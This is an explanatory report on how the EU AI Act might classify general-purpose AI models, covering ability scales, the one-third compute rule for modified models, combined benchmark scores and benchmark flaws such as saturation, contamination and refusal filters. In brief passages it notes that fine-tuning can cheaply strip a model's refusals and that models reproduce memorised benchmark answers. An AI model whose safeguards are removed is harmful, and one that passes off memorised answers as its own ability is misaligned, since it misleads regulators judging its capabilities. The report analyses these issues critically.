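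Some descriptions overstate these results. ADeLe reached 0.85 or higher for only five of the 15 models on familiar tasks and for none on unfamiliar benchmarks, but Burden and colleagues say it did so "routinely". Microsoft, whose researchers co-wrote the paper, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks in its summary, *ADeLe*. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks.

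ADeLe's developers acknowledge other limits. The method covers only text, so it can't test image generators, although the Commission's indicator includes models that make images from text. It also has very few good questions at level 5 or above. In a note written after *Nature* published the paper in 2026, the ADeLe Team add that this first version dates from March 2025 and that much more powerful models have come out since. The shortage of hard questions isn't a serious problem for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because any sensible cut-off would be well below the top of the scale.

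### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often adapt a model that someone else has trained, for example by fine-tuning it on legal documents. If the result counts as a new general-purpose model, the company that made the changes becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a modified model counts as a new one depends on who made the changes. The original provider's updates remain part of the same model. Orrick notes that the compute threshold for a new model applies only to other companies, which the guidelines call "downstream modifiers".

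According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the test for those companies is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its published answers, the Commission says that companies will become providers in this way only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. Companies that exceed it have duties only for the modification, not the whole model.

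To reach the one-third threshold, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's threshold for systemic risk. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model has high-impact capabilities, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold must also notify the Commission, as the developer of a new frontier model would.

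If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3 implies a threshold of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for modifying that model. A company that couldn't make an estimate would face a threshold about 46 times lower, which gives it a reason to try to make one.

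### Measuring a change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on how differently the modified model behaves, regardless of who modified it. Its opening example is a provider working on the next version of its own model, the case that the Commission's rule leaves out.

The Act already has a concept of "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues found it of little use here, because it refers partly to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

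Their preferred method is to measure both versions with ADeLe and compare their scores in the four domains. They add up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

Suppose a company fine-tunes the invented model from the earlier example. Its reasoning rises from 2.5 to 3.9, its comprehension falls from 5.0 to 4.8, its conceptualisation rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and its attention stays the same. The distance is 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. An alternative is to take only the largest change, 1.4, but this ignores the other changes. Using the sum also helps when a company modifies a model in several steps, because the distances for the steps add up to the total as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. The company then can't hide a large change by splitting it into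 small ones.

The other method compares individual answers. Two models can have the same abilities and still get different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

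The simplest version uses only the answer each model picks. If two unrelated models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they will both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they will agree on about 65.3% of questions by chance. If the original and modified models actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models. The full version is more informative because it uses the probability each model gives to every option, but a tester needs access to those probabilities.

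Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are supposed to be broad, and because a regulator could reuse results from the test of generality. The results of comparing answers depend heavily on the choice of questions, though this is useful when the regulator cares about a particular subject.

They don't suggest a threshold for either method. They argue that how much change makes a model new is a policy choice, and they lack data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new. The threshold could not be zero, since even the same model can give different answers when it runs twice.

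Testing every modified model would be a burden, so they also consider signs of change that are easier to measure, such as the cost of the modification or the compute and data it used. The one-third rule relies on one such sign. But equal amounts of compute can have very different effects. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added parameters and use far less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one.

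Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which researchers modify a model with one method at several strengths and measure how much its abilities change. For example, researchers could store the parameters of several models at lower and lower precision and test each version. If the results were predictable, a regulator could set a limit on the modification itself and skip the testing. They did not run these experiments, so the study provides no evidence on how well a third of the original compute predicts a change in behaviour.

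### What each approach would catch

The table compares the approaches on some typical cases, supposing that a regulator had set sensible thresholds for the two behavioural measures.

| Change to the model | One-third rule | Ability scores | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company trains it further, using half the original compute | Caught | Caught if broad abilities change | Caught if many answers change |
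| Another company greatly improves its reasoning at low cost | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Another company cheaply adds expert knowledge of pathogens | Missed | Mostly missed | Caught if the questions cover the subject |
| Another company cheaply trains it to stop refusing harmful requests | Missed | Missed | Probably missed by ordinary benchmarks |
| The original provider makes a major update | Never a new model | Caught if broad abilities change | Caught if many answers change |
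| A user adds tools or better prompts | Not a modification | Not a modification | Not a modification |

The one-third rule can miss large improvements in capability. DeepSeek-R1's later training greatly improved its reasoning but took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. If another company had done that later training, it would have stayed under the one-third threshold and would not have become the provider of a new model.

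The rule can also produce the opposite error. A company could use half as much compute as the original training took in a failed attempt to improve a model and, by this criterion alone, become the provider of a "new" model that behaves much like the old one. This is probably rare, since few companies would release such an expensive failure.

The gap is less serious for original providers because they are already responsible for the model. They must keep its documentation up to date and, if it has systemic risk, assess those risks throughout its life. They avoid only having to prepare a new model's documentation from scratch. But if another company makes a dangerous change using little compute, the rule may leave nobody with a provider's duties for that change.

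The ability scores would not help much with the most worrying of these changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to be highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects could affect whether it has systemic risk. But none of their four domains measures knowledge, so such a model might score almost the same as before. Adding ADeLe's knowledge scales would be an obvious improvement, although even its natural sciences scale is very broad.

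A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests behaves differently, but its abilities may be exactly the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring such tendencies, which they call propensities, alongside abilities, but leave this for future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since addressed how to measure propensities, using ADeLe's ratings of questions as part of its method.

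The shortage of hard questions becomes a problem for the strongest models. In the JRC's results, o1 already averages 5.33, above the highest level that ADeLe describes separately. Two versions of a much stronger model could both answer nearly everything correctly, and the distance between them would be close to zero even if one was far more capable. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second set of instructions, which would sort the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10 and above. Someone would also have to find or write enough questions at those levels.

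## Combining benchmark scores into one capability measure

A regulator has to compare a general-purpose model with the most advanced models to decide whether it has high-impact capabilities. The comparison is easy with a single benchmark, but when there are several, one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each skill.

In their study for the JRC, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose combining a model's benchmark scores into a single number and comparing it with the number for a *reference model*, an existing model that the regulator considers borderline. Under their proposal, a model that scores at least as high as the reference would count as having high-impact capabilities. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines contain such a score.

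### Observational scaling laws

Researchers usually study how AI models improve with scale by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this expense by collecting the scores of 77 existing models on eight benchmarks, which covered subjects from school mathematics to common sense. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way.

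Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so the eight scores overlapped a lot. Ruan and colleagues condensed them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method.

A chart can show each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud. A model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its two scores, and no other line preserves as much of the difference between models. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures the remaining differences, such as a model being better at mathematics than its programming score would suggest. The procedure is the same with eight benchmarks.

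In this data, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread), and the first three together captured about 97%. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability, but PCA uses only the spread of the scores and doesn't identify what a component measures.

Two findings make the first component interesting to a regulator. Within a model family, it rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. The components also helped to predict results that were not used to calculate them. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents from the results of much weaker models. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet, and that September they found that the predictions held up for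 newer models.

Those predictions used three components, but Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the first, so some of the evidence may not carry over. Programming skill was especially important for predicting how well models worked as agents, and in Ruan and colleagues' analysis it dominated a component other than the first.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that an expert group from several disciplines could oversee the choice of benchmarks. They want each benchmark to be widely accepted and offer more than 100 citations as a possible sign of this, though they admit that such indicators are arbitrary. Each benchmark should measure general ability or a skill that the others leave out. It should also separate the best models, so they would drop any benchmark on which the top three are within one percentage point of the maximum. If providers test their own models,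 the questions have to be public. A test probably takes too many resources if it costs more than $1,000 or if a skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it.

They propose six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic questions with ten options each | Yes |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Yes |
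| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems in a mathematics collection | Yes |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Yes |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Fix problems in real software | No |
| MLE-Bench (a "lite" selection) | Carry out machine-learning engineering tasks | No |

The study specifies how to run the tests, since small changes in the set-up can affect the scores. On the first four benchmarks, the model writes out its reasoning and sees no worked examples. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and each of the other three benchmarks three times, then averages the three results. On the last two benchmarks, the model works as an agent with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor.

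Hobbhahn and colleagues write that the basket should include at least one test of agents, but their worked example leaves out both of the basket's agent tests. Their published formula therefore uses only short, self-contained problems, which is a serious gap for judging agents.

### Calculating the score

The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It then takes three steps:

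1. For each column, calculate the average score and the standard deviation, which shows how far scores typically lie from the average. Subtract the average from every score and divide by the standard deviation. This puts all the benchmarks on the same scale.
2. Find the first principal component of the standardised table, which gives a weight for each benchmark.
3. Standardise a new model's scores with the same averages and standard deviations, multiply each by its weight, and add them up.

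Because the averages, standard deviations and weights stay fixed until the next update, the third step reduces to a short formula. For 33 models and four benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues get:

score = (1.98 × HumanEval) + (2.30 × MATH-level-5) + (2.60 × MMLU-Pro) + (3.27 × GPQA-diamond) − 5.25

The benchmark scores go in as fractions, and an average model in the table gets about zero. In the same order, GPT-4o scored 0.902, 0.476, 0.735 and 0.439:

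(1.98 × 0.902) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The study gives 0.993, because it uses unrounded weights.

The four benchmarks have almost equal weights once their scores are standardised, between 23% and 26% of the total. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier in the formula because its scores vary the least. Their standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, compared with about 23 for HumanEval, so a one-point lead on GPQA-diamond is more unusual and adds more to the combined score.

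Some of the results, with a plain average of the four benchmark scores for comparison:

| Model | Combined score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 3.107 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.827 | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.108 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | 63.8% |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.942 | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.658 | 26.5% |

If GPT-4o is the reference model, Mistral Large misses the threshold by only 0.051. It scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. The shortfall is equivalent to about 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond, or about three of its 198 questions, so a provider's legal duties could depend on a difference that small.

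### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model affects the outcome far more than the details of the formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o only as an illustration, and nine of the 33 models reach its score. Only two would reach the score of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic choices for July 2025, but leave the regulator to choose based on legal, policy and risk considerations.

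No statistical method can determine how many models count as "the most advanced". In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties.

A regulator could look for a natural gap in the scores, but GPT-4o isn't next to one. The scores around it are 1.108, 0.993, 0.942 and 0.798. There are wider gaps higher up, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1-mini. A cutoff at the first would leave a leading group of six models, and a cutoff at the second would leave three. With 33 models, such gaps may only reflect which models the researchers happened to test.

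Newer models quickly overtake a reference model. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* shows that GPT-4o ranked first of 56 models on Epoch's capability index at release. It now ranks 169th of 248. If the EU had fixed GPT-4o as its reference in 2024 and used that index, well over 100 models would now qualify.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. At each update, the threshold should separate the weakest model in the leading group from the strongest model outside it, so a model could lose its status as better ones appear. Even six months may be too slow, because Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led its index for much more than three months. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023.

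### Cheaper and simpler versions

Testing every model on six benchmarks would waste money, so the study proposes a series of gates. The percentages are illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Those that are left take the other benchmarks, and the tester calculates the combined score.

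In the study's data, the first gate alone removes 19 of the 33 models. All nine models that reach GPT-4o's combined score pass both gates, so the shortcut would have missed none of them at this threshold.

The second gate needs clearer wording because it doesn't specify whether a model is excluded for failing either test or only for failing both. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, so whether it is excluded depends on which rule applies.

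Under the formula, strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another, but under the gates it can't. A model that scored 60% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond and 95% on mathematics and programming would get about 2.3 under the formula, more than twice GPT-4o's score, but would fail at the first gate. Small models with a lot of training in reasoning could have scores like these. To include them, a regulator would need to lower the first gate or make an exception for outstanding results on other benchmarks.

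Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a version without the complicated weights. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, using either equal weights or weights the regulator chooses. They think this would lose very little accuracy, and the table above supports them, since the plain average puts those seven models in the same order. This version is probably the better choice for a legal rule because a provider can check an average by hand and a court can understand it. Choosing the weights openly would also make clear that they are a policy decision.

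### How stable the ranking is

The study tests whether the ranking survives three kinds of disturbance: random noise in the scores, missing benchmarks and missing models. It measures the change with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. A tau of 1 means that all pairs stay in the same order, and −1 means that they all reverse. Since 33 models make 528 pairs, it is easy to convert the results into the number of pairs that switch places:

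| Disturbance | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2.5 points | 0.966 | 9 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark missing | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks missing | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

The study gives two values for noise of 10 points, 0.7208 and 0.8182. The higher value is probably correct, because the lower one does not correspond to a whole number of pairs.

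The ranking also hardly changes when the researchers leave out models. Over 100 random trials, the average tau is 0.978 with 20 models missing and 0.813 with 30 missing. This stability is less impressive than it looks because, if the benchmarks rise and fall together, almost any set of roughly equal weights gives a similar ranking, whichever models the weights come from. Similarly, removing one of the four benchmarks leaves most of the score unchanged.

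The ranking is much less stable near the threshold, where the order of models matters to a regulator. Under the formula, noise of 2.5 points on every benchmark shifts a model's combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. If both models had that much noise, Mistral Large would score higher than GPT-4o about two times in five.

A disturbance of 2.5 points is small for a test as short as GPQA-diamond, though Hobbhahn and colleagues describe these disturbances as big. When a model gets 42% of 198 questions right, the standard error from the limited number of questions is about 3.5 points. Running the same questions three times reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. Each score should therefore come with a margin of error, and a regulator should look for other evidence when a score is within that margin of a threshold.

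Epoch publishes such ranges for its index. In mid-2026 it scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with a range from 158 to 169, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with a range from 158 to 170. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so nobody could tell with confidence from these scores which model was more capable.

### Errors in the data

The table behind the formula contains some results that are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on MATH-level-5, the third-best mathematics result in the table and slightly above o1-preview. The mathematics score could come from a failed test, or it could be one of the few missing values that the researchers estimated statistically. The larger Llama 2 13B scores zero on three of the four benchmarks.

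Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the problem with DeepSeek-R1 and warn that there may be others. But they included these models when they calculated the weights, which affects every other model's score. Four models, with HumanEval scores between 0% and 23%, account for about three-quarters of the variance on that benchmark. Without them, its standard deviation would fall from about 23 points to 10. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so a point on HumanEval would then count for more than twice as much, other things being equal.

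Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes" in the main text, but in the annexes they describe the example as a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous. The assessment in the annexes is more accurate. The data show that the procedure is feasible, but the EU should not use these weights.

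### Does it measure capability?

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not prove that the score measures capability. Suppose someone measured 33 children with four slightly different rulers and called the combined result "intelligence". The result would rank the children by height, yet the ranking would remain stable if the measurements were slightly noisy, one ruler were dropped or most of the children were left out.

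Better evidence comes from predicting results on tests that weren't used to calculate the score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this for 38 models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They left out one benchmark at a time, calculated the first component from the others using only earlier models, and used it to predict how later models would do on the missing one. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and 14.6 for release date alone. Hobbhahn co-authored both studies, so this isn't independent support, but it is a more demanding test than any in the JRC study.

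In the JRC data, the first component captures 69% of the variance, and the next two capture 18% and 6%. With four unrelated benchmarks, each component would capture about 25%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found a strong common factor, which captured 75% of the variance. The paper interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current tests, many of which measure much the same thing.

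Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The benchmarks therefore share a common factor of some kind, but its cause is harder to establish.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares the problem with a long dispute about human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this statistical pattern *g*. Some think a single underlying ability causes it, while others think it merely summarises many overlapping abilities. The correlations alone can't settle this for people or for AI models.

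Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component largely reflects model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns also objects that PCA treats all variation in the scores as meaningful, including measurement error. In the JRC data, for example, a broken run can lower several scores at once, and PCA then counts the failure as low capability.

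Benchmark scores may also be correlated partly because models improve over time. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks, using results from July 2026. The first component captured 79% of the variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no change.

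This objection applies only partly to the EU's purpose, because newer models really are more capable and the Act's comparison is with the best models, whenever they were released. But a score that mostly separates new models from old ones may be poor at separating models released within a few months of each other, and those will be the difficult cases.

### Whether one number is enough

The common factor may also be getting weaker as developers specialise. Krakauer analysed almost the same types of benchmark as the JRC study and found that the first component captured 90% of the variance across 19 models. Its share on four benchmarks was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from only four models, so it is only weak evidence of a trend.

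Zhu's larger study is more reliable. It includes four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu predicted the results on each of them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with one family of prediction methods, though those methods were less accurate overall. The economic benchmarks also did not form a separate factor.

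This suggests that a single score would still be meaningful if the JRC basket included tests of agents. The ranking would probably stay similar, but the total would lose some of the information in the separate results, so a regulator should keep both.

The information lost in a single score can reflect a developer's priorities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied a similar analysis to a much more varied set of benchmarks, and the first component captured only about half of the variance. Models scored higher on the second component if they were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

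Epoch describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world.

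The difference matters for the law. In a deep world, a good general score should reveal most dangerous models, because a model could not become exceptional at biology while remaining mediocre at everything else. In a contingent world, a developer could build such a model, and a combined score would not reveal its ability in biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

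### Keeping one scale as the tests change

The planned six-monthly updates create a problem because a PCA score has meaning only within one table of models and benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the score stops rising once models reach the maximum on all its benchmarks. After a regulator replaces those benchmarks, a score of 0.993 no longer means the same thing. The regulator would have to test the reference model on every new set of benchmarks, which is easy while the model remains available, but companies regularly retire old models.

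The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4o has fallen to 169th, combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from models that have been tested on more than one of them. If the same models score 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one, the new test is harder, and good results on it count for more. Models therefore don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set its arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

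An index of this kind would suit a moving legal threshold better than a fixed basket of benchmarks, because it can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmarks. However, it would weaken legal certainty, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. A model just below the threshold could end up above it because of results for another provider's model. The EU could avoid this by freezing the scale between updates.

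The index shares the main weakness of the JRC score. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. To address this, Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

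## Why benchmark scores can mislead a regulator

A combined score can only be as good as the test results that go into it, and the Joint Research Centre's (JRC) own staff have sharply criticised those tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks and sorts the problems into nine groups. Three of its seven authors also edited the JRC study that proposes the combined score.

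One of the review's examples is a model that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The review also cites an analysis of 24 language-model benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results.

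Eriksson and colleagues looked specifically for criticism of benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each problem is. They also leave remedies to later work. Still, several of the problems they describe could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. The table applies this test to five of their six benchmarks and omits the sixth, MLE-Bench, because they give no scores for it.

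| Benchmark | Three highest scores | Date | Gap between third score and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4%, 91.6%, 91.5% | September 2026 | 8.5 points |
| GPQA-diamond | 96.3%, 96.1%, 95.3% | November 2026 | 4.7 points |
| SWE-Bench-verified | 95.5%, 95.0%, 93.9% | June 2026 | 6.1 points |
| HumanEval | 97.0%, 95.1%, 93.9% | February 2025 | 6.1 points |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2%, 88.0%, 73.0% | February 2025 | 27.0 points |

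The MMLU-Pro scores come from *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI. The GPQA-diamond scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, where the top two results are the same model at different settings. R&D World (2026) collected the SWE-Bench-verified scores from developers' publications. The last two rows come from the JRC study and leave out one obviously faulty mathematics result. The scores in those rows are nearly two years old, and the study already described it as plausible in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated.

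The JRC's test can miss saturation. On these figures, it classifies none of the five benchmarks as saturated, but Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models because it considers that benchmark saturated, with a best score of 92.4%. Some questions probably have wrong answers in the key, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling for this reason, but someone would first have to work out how many questions are faulty.

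On GPQA-diamond, the gap between 96.3% and 95.3% is two questions. A regulator would do better to ask whether the best models' scores differ by more than the measurement error, which they clearly no longer do on this benchmark.

Saturation also limits the combined score. A model that answered every question on the four benchmarks correctly would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro and 93.2% on GPQA-diamond in Vals AI's tests. If it also scored 98% on each of the other two benchmarks, its combined score would be about 4.37. A better model could then score at most about half a point higher, which is a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

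The 35 highest MMLU-Pro results on Vals AI's list are already within 5.3 points of each other. That range is worth 0.14 in the formula, about as much as a modest amount of random noise would shift it. The proposed first gate, a minimum of 65% on MMLU-Pro, also filters out little now, since 130 of the 138 results on the list would pass it.

The Act compares models with "the most advanced", which now score too close to the ceiling on the four benchmarks to be distinguished from one another. This would not matter if the EU kept a weak reference model such as GPT-4o, which scores far below the ceiling.

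### Contamination

Benchmark questions often end up in a model's training data, because the questions and answers are on the internet. The model may then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. In 2023, according to Eriksson and colleagues, two researchers tested GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but failed every easy problem added after that date.

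SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, is a more recent case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's tasks over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite the fix for a task, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone.

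OpenAI also had engineers check 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that was not in the problem description.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds, but later scores give some idea. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score on the 500 tasks would be about 84%. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses, since a strong programmer can sometimes anticipate what a test requires. But memorization more likely explains many of them, because OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass.

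Contamination mostly makes a model look stronger than it is, so a regulator may classify a mediocre model as one of the most advanced. It can also cause a regulator to overlook advanced models. If the reference model has memorised some of the answers, its score sets the threshold too high, and equally capable models with cleaner training data fall below it.

The usual remedy is a hidden test set, with questions that developers have never seen. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep one and test models on it through an online interface. But they also want providers to test their own models, which requires public questions. A test can use both kinds. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the JRC studies, points to AI Luminate, a safety test that combines public and private prompts. If a model did much better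 on the public prompts, the regulator would have good reason to suspect contamination.

Hidden test questions are hard to keep secret, however, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The EU would need an agreement or a legal power to stop providers from keeping its test questions.

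Evaluators can also keep writing new questions, which works well against contamination. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on software vulnerabilities from the previous three months because the model might have seen older ones in training. But each new set of questions can be easier or harder than the last, so scores from different dates are difficult to compare.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

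DeepSeek-R1's combined score of −2.66 is the clearest example of a misleading score in the JRC study. The model kept reaching its text limit before it answered, and it got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.2% in Vals AI's test. Another reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other three benchmarks, which also looks like a failed run.

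This error would have changed the outcome of a legal decision. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had scored 83.2% on MMLU-Pro and only matched DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model DeepSeek built it from, on the other three benchmarks. Its combined score would have been about 1.99, twice GPT-4o's 0.99. With GPT-4o as the reference model, DeepSeek-R1 would have had high-impact capabilities. Its training compute was well under 10^25 FLOP, so the compute presumption would not have applied either.

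The proposed gates could also have hidden the mistake. A score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro looks plausible for a mediocre model, and testing would have stopped there, before GPQA-diamond. The model's 7.1% on that later test was the warning sign, because random guessing on its four-option questions would give 25%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions, ideally as ready-made software. This is a good idea, but their instructions for the four question-and-answer tests don't specify how much text a model may write, so they wouldn't prevent the same failure. A regulator should also require testers to report how many answers were missing or cut off, and treat a run with many such answers as invalid.

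Refusals are a newer reason that benchmark scores can mislead. Anthropic screens prompts to Claude Fable 5 with separate filters, which block many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or pass them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA-diamond when a weaker Claude model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong. Counting them as wrong lowered its rank from second to 94th. The difference between the two scores is worth 1.23 in the JRC formula, more than GPT-4o's entire score.

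The filters stayed in use on later versions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that weaker models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on one engineering test, and that the score dropped from 22.90% to 10.69% when those tasks were counted as failures.

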